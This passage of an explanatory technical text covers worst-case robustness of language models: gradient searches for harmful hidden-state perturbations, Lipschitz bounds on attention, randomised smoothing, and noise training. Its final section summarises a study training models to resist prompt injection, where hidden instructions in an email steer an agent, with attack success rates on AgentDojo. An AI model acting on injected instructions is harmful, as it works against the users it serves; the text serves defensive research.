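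- for claims about how the model normally works, a comparison with perturbations that real text can produce

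## Can a model be shown to be robust to every small perturbation?

A model can in principle be shown to be robust to every small perturbation, but existing methods either guarantee very little for large language models or give guarantees only for a modified version of the model. Most experiments in the earlier sections measured average-case robustness, a model's tolerance of typical random perturbations. Worst-case robustness is tolerance of every perturbation up to a given size, including the most harmful.

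### Why random noise misses the worst case

Suppose the most probable token leads the runner-up by 5 logits, and random noise of some fixed length changes this lead with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the lead responds linearly to the perturbation, the noise changes the token only when it reduces the lead by more than ten standard deviations, which happens about once in 10²³ samples. But random noise in 4,096 dimensions typically has about 1/64 of its length along any given direction. A perturbation of the same length in the direction that reduces the lead fastest would therefore reduce it by 32 logits, and one less than a sixth as long would change the token.

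A test with a million noise samples would find no failures in this model. The 3/*n* rule would then correctly put the failure rate below about three in a million, even though a harmful perturbation exists.

A gradient search looks directly for the harmful direction. It computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the lead changes with each entry of the hidden state, and takes a small step in the direction that reduces the lead fastest. It then repeats these steps, shortening the perturbation whenever it exceeds the allowed size.

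Finding a perturbation that makes the model fail shows that it is not robust at that size, but a search that finds none does not prove robustness, because a better search still might. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out that stronger attacks later broke many defences for image classifiers that had seemed to work. In *How Smooth Is Attention?*, Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) used a gradient search to look for the inputs to which attention is most sensitive. The search did poorly, so they constructed such inputs from theory instead.

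### Limiting how fast the output can change

A Lipschitz bound can rule out failures without any search. A function *f* has the Lipschitz bound *K* if

|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*)| ≤ *K* · |*x* − *y*|

for all inputs *x* and *y*. The smallest such *K* is the function's Lipschitz constant. The exponential function has no Lipschitz bound, because its slope grows without limit.

Suppose the function from a hidden state to the logits has a Lipschitz bound of *K*, so that a perturbation of length *r* moves the vector of logits by at most *Kr*. The difference between any two logits then changes by at most √2 · *Kr*, so a token that leads by *m* stays ahead under every perturbation shorter than *m*/(√2 · *K*). With a lead of 5 and a *K* of 10, this length is about 0.35.

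Finding a small enough *K* is hard. Computing the exact constant is intractable even for simple networks, so researchers usually find a bound for each layer and multiply the bounds. If each of 32 layers can at most double a difference, the product is 2³², or about four billion. The true constant may be far smaller, because the direction one layer stretches most may not be the direction the next layer stretches most.

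Measuring how much a model's layers amplify a change gives more realistic numbers but doesn't guarantee robustness. Hu and colleagues used three measurements to predict which rewordings would turn a correct answer into a wrong one: the correct answer's lead over the alternatives, the size of the change entering a group of layers, and how much those layers amplified it. When the layers shrank the change, they treated this as a description of what happened with those rewordings, not as proof that the model is stable.

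### Does attention have a Lipschitz bound?

*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proved that the output of standard dot-product attention can change arbitrarily fast with its input if inputs can be arbitrarily large. The proof considers a token whose vector is zero. All its attention scores are equal, so its output is the average over all tokens. If the vector moves slightly away from zero, weight shifts from the tokens on one side to those on the other. The output moves faster when the tokens are further apart.

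The simplest example has three tokens with one entry each, 0, *s* and −*s*, and sets all the attention weights that training would normally determine to 1. When the first token moves, its output changes at a rate of

1/3 + 2*s*²/3

This is 1 for *s* = 1, 67 for *s* = 10 and 6,667 for *s* = 100, so no single *K* works for every *s*. Kim and colleagues also designed a form of attention that scores tokens by distance and has a finite bound for a text of a given length, but GPT-2, Llama and BERT score them by dot product.

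In these models, normalisation limits the size of the vectors that attention receives. Castin and colleagues derived bounds for this case. If a text has *n* tokens and no token's vector is longer than *R*, the Lipschitz constant of one attention head is at most

- √3 · ‖*V*‖ · √(‖*A*‖²*R*⁴(4*n* + 1) + *n*) without a mask, as in BERT
- √3 · ‖*V*‖ · √(‖*A*‖²*R*⁴(*n* + 1) + *n*) with a causal mask, as in GPT-2

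Here ‖*A*‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix used to compute the attention scores can stretch a vector, and ‖*V*‖ is the corresponding factor for the matrix that produces the output. Both bounds grow roughly with the square root of the text's length. One reason is that many tokens can attend to the same token. If that token's vector changes, up to *n* outputs change by a similar amount, and their combined change can be up to about √*n* times as large as the change in one output.

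For long texts, the bound with a causal mask is about half the bound without one. Both are upper bounds, so this doesn't show that causal models are less sensitive. The bounds are also high. Measurements by Castin and colleagues imply that ‖*A*‖*R*² is roughly 100 or more in BERT and GPT-2. If it is 100 and ‖*V*‖ is 1, the bounds for one head in one layer with 100 tokens are about 3,470 without a mask and 1,740 with one.

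Castin and colleagues also measured sensitivity on passages of up to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles. For each passage, they calculated how much an attention layer would stretch a tiny perturbation in the most sensitive direction. This factor grew roughly with the fourth root of the passage's length, with or without a mask, so a passage 16 times as long was about twice as sensitive. It grew with the square root of the length on inputs they constructed to be sensitive, in which one vector was set apart from *n* − 1 identical ones. A bound for all inputs has to allow for such cases even if no text comes close to them. The measurements on real text cannot replace a bound, because they apply only to infinitesimal perturbations, and sensitivity may be higher a short distance from the inputs measured.

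Normalisation also makes it harder to bound the whole network's sensitivity, because normalising a hidden state with an RMS of 0.01 can magnify a small change to it a hundredfold.

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained transformers without normalisation and limited the weights throughout training. A model with 145 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 10 predicted 21.2% of the tokens in web text correctly, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. When they loosened the limits enough to match the ordinary model's accuracy, the bound rose to 10²⁶⁴. If the top token leads by 5 logits, this bound guarantees an unchanged prediction only for perturbations shorter than about 10⁻²⁶³, which is far below the computer's rounding error.

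In practice the model stayed far from this worst case. Its largest activation on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. A smaller bound can also accompany real robustness in small networks. Newhouse and colleagues compared two image classifiers that were both about 45% accurate, with bounds of 15.2 and 7,619. The classifier with the smaller bound stayed more accurate as attacks grew stronger.

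### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing does get a worst-case guarantee from random noise, but only by changing the model. Cohen and colleagues used it for image classifiers. A smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to the input many times, runs the original classifier on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. In a language model, the input could be a hidden state and the answer the next token. If the smoothed model returns token A, it will still return A after any perturbation of the hidden state shorter than

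*R* = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each entry. Under this noise, the original model returns A with probability at least *p*_A and any other token with probability at most *p*_B. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33.

With σ = 0.175, *p*_A = 0.99 and *p*_B = 0.01, the radius *R* is 0.0875 × 4.65, or about 0.41. In 4,096 dimensions the noise has a length of about 11.2, so the guarantee covers perturbations only up to a radius that is less than 4% of the noise's length. A perturbation of this size turns a hidden state of length 64 by at most about 0.4 degrees.

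The radius is so small because the guarantee has to hold even for the most vulnerable original model that the probabilities allow. That model has a flat boundary between the two answers, at right angles to the perturbation. If 99% of the noisy copies fall on the correct side, the boundary is 2.33σ away, and a perturbation of that length makes both answers equally common among the copies. Only the noise along the direction of the perturbation matters, however long the noise is in total. Cohen and colleagues also proved that these probabilities alone can't justify a larger radius.

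Nobody can calculate *p*_A exactly for a neural network, so researchers estimate a lower limit on it from repeated noisy runs. The table shows the radius for σ = 0.175 at 99.9% confidence in the best case, where every run gives the same token.

| Noisy runs | Lower limit on *p*_A | Radius *R* | Share of the noise's length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.26 | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 0.43 | 3.8% |
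| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 0.56 | 5.0% |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 0.67 | 6.0% |

The guarantee covers only the smoothed model. The original model could still fail after a perturbation of length 0.01 if the region where it fails is so small that random noise rarely lands there. Getting the guarantee would mean using the smoothed model, which needs many noisy runs for every token.

Smoothing can also reduce accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a smoothed classifier was right 67% of the time with σ = 0.25, but only 44% of the time with σ = 1. With σ = 0.25, it was provably right under every perturbation up to a length of 0.5 for 49% of the images. Cohen and colleagues had trained these classifiers on noisy images, whereas most language models are not trained with comparable noise in their hidden states.

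Long texts are harder to guarantee because each token needs its own guarantee, and many tokens are much less certain than 99%. If the model picks one token 60% of the time under noise and another 40% of the time, the radius is only 0.04. At 99.9% confidence per token, the chance that at least one of 200 guarantees is wrong could be as high as 20%. If the noise is added to the hidden states of 100 tokens at once, *R* limits the combined length of the changes to all 100 states. If each state moves equally far, it can move by only a tenth of *R*.

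Gaussian noise also can't be added directly to words, which are discrete, as *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out. *CluCERT* (2025) instead masks words at random and replaces them with similar ones, then certifies the label that a classifier gives the sentence. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) adds a classifier that sorts the many possible answers into categories. The resulting guarantee might cover whether a long answer is harmful, but not its wording. None of the three methods certifies a language model against perturbations of its hidden states.

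### What does training achieve?

Training can make a model more robust on average without guaranteeing robustness in the worst case. In *HyPe*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BERT and similar models while adding random noise to the hidden states entering each layer, then removed the noise for testing. They tested mainly on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks that includes MNLI and QQP.

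On four of the smaller GLUE datasets, BERT-large's average score rose from 79.15 to 80.75. On four larger datasets, the score of a related model, RoBERTa-large, rose from 92.21 to at most 92.43. The gain was seven to eight points when Yuan and colleagues used only 1,000 training examples per dataset. Ordinary fine-tuning was unstable with so little data.

It is unclear how much of BERT's gain came from the noise. The score of 80.75 uses the best noise size for each dataset. With one size for all four datasets, the gain was between 0.8 and 1.4 points, and noise with σ = 0.00001 worked at least as well as noise a thousand times larger. Yuan and colleagues also switched off dropout when they added noise. When they left it on, the gain fell by about half. Training a model with neither noise nor dropout would help separate the effect of adding noise from that of removing dropout.

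They also tested BERT-large on sentences from AdvGLUE, which other researchers had altered to mislead language models. Training with noise raised accuracy from 40.5% to 48.6% at judging whether one sentence implies another, and from 33.0% to 34.5% at classifying sentiment. Guessing would score about 50% on either task, so the model was still easy to mislead.

In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) trained models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads during a task, such as an email. The model learned to give the same next-token probabilities with the hidden instructions as the original model gave without them. An injection changes the input text instead of adding noise to hidden states, but they also measured its effect inside the model by comparing Gemma-4-12B's hidden states for 88 pairs of contexts, with and without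 an injection. SecAlign++ in the table is an earlier training method.

| | Original model | SecAlign++ | RAISED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative change in the hidden state at layer 31, where it peaked | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| KL divergence from the original model's prediction without the injection | 0.338 | 0.062 | 0.011 |
| Cases out of 72 in which the model began the injected action | 45 | 10 | 9 |

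RAISED roughly halved the change in the hidden state, but the KL divergence fell by a factor of about 30. If the divergence grew with the square of the change, halving the change would explain only a factor of about 4, so training probably also altered the direction of the change or how later layers respond to it. The remaining change of 0.23 is about 36 times as large, relative to the hidden state, as the perturbations covered in the smoothing example.

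On AgentDojo, a set of tests in which models use tools such as email and online banking, RAISED reduced the success rate of attacks on Gemma from 39.5% to 1.0%. The share of tasks that the model completed when not under attack fell from 84.5% to 83.5%. This is a large improvement in average behaviour, but the attackers had not adapted their instructions to the trained model. Dhouib and colleagues also tried an attack program that learns from its successes against a particular model. For most combinations of model and defence, the program never succeeded and so had nothing to learn from, and they decline to count this as evidence of robustness.
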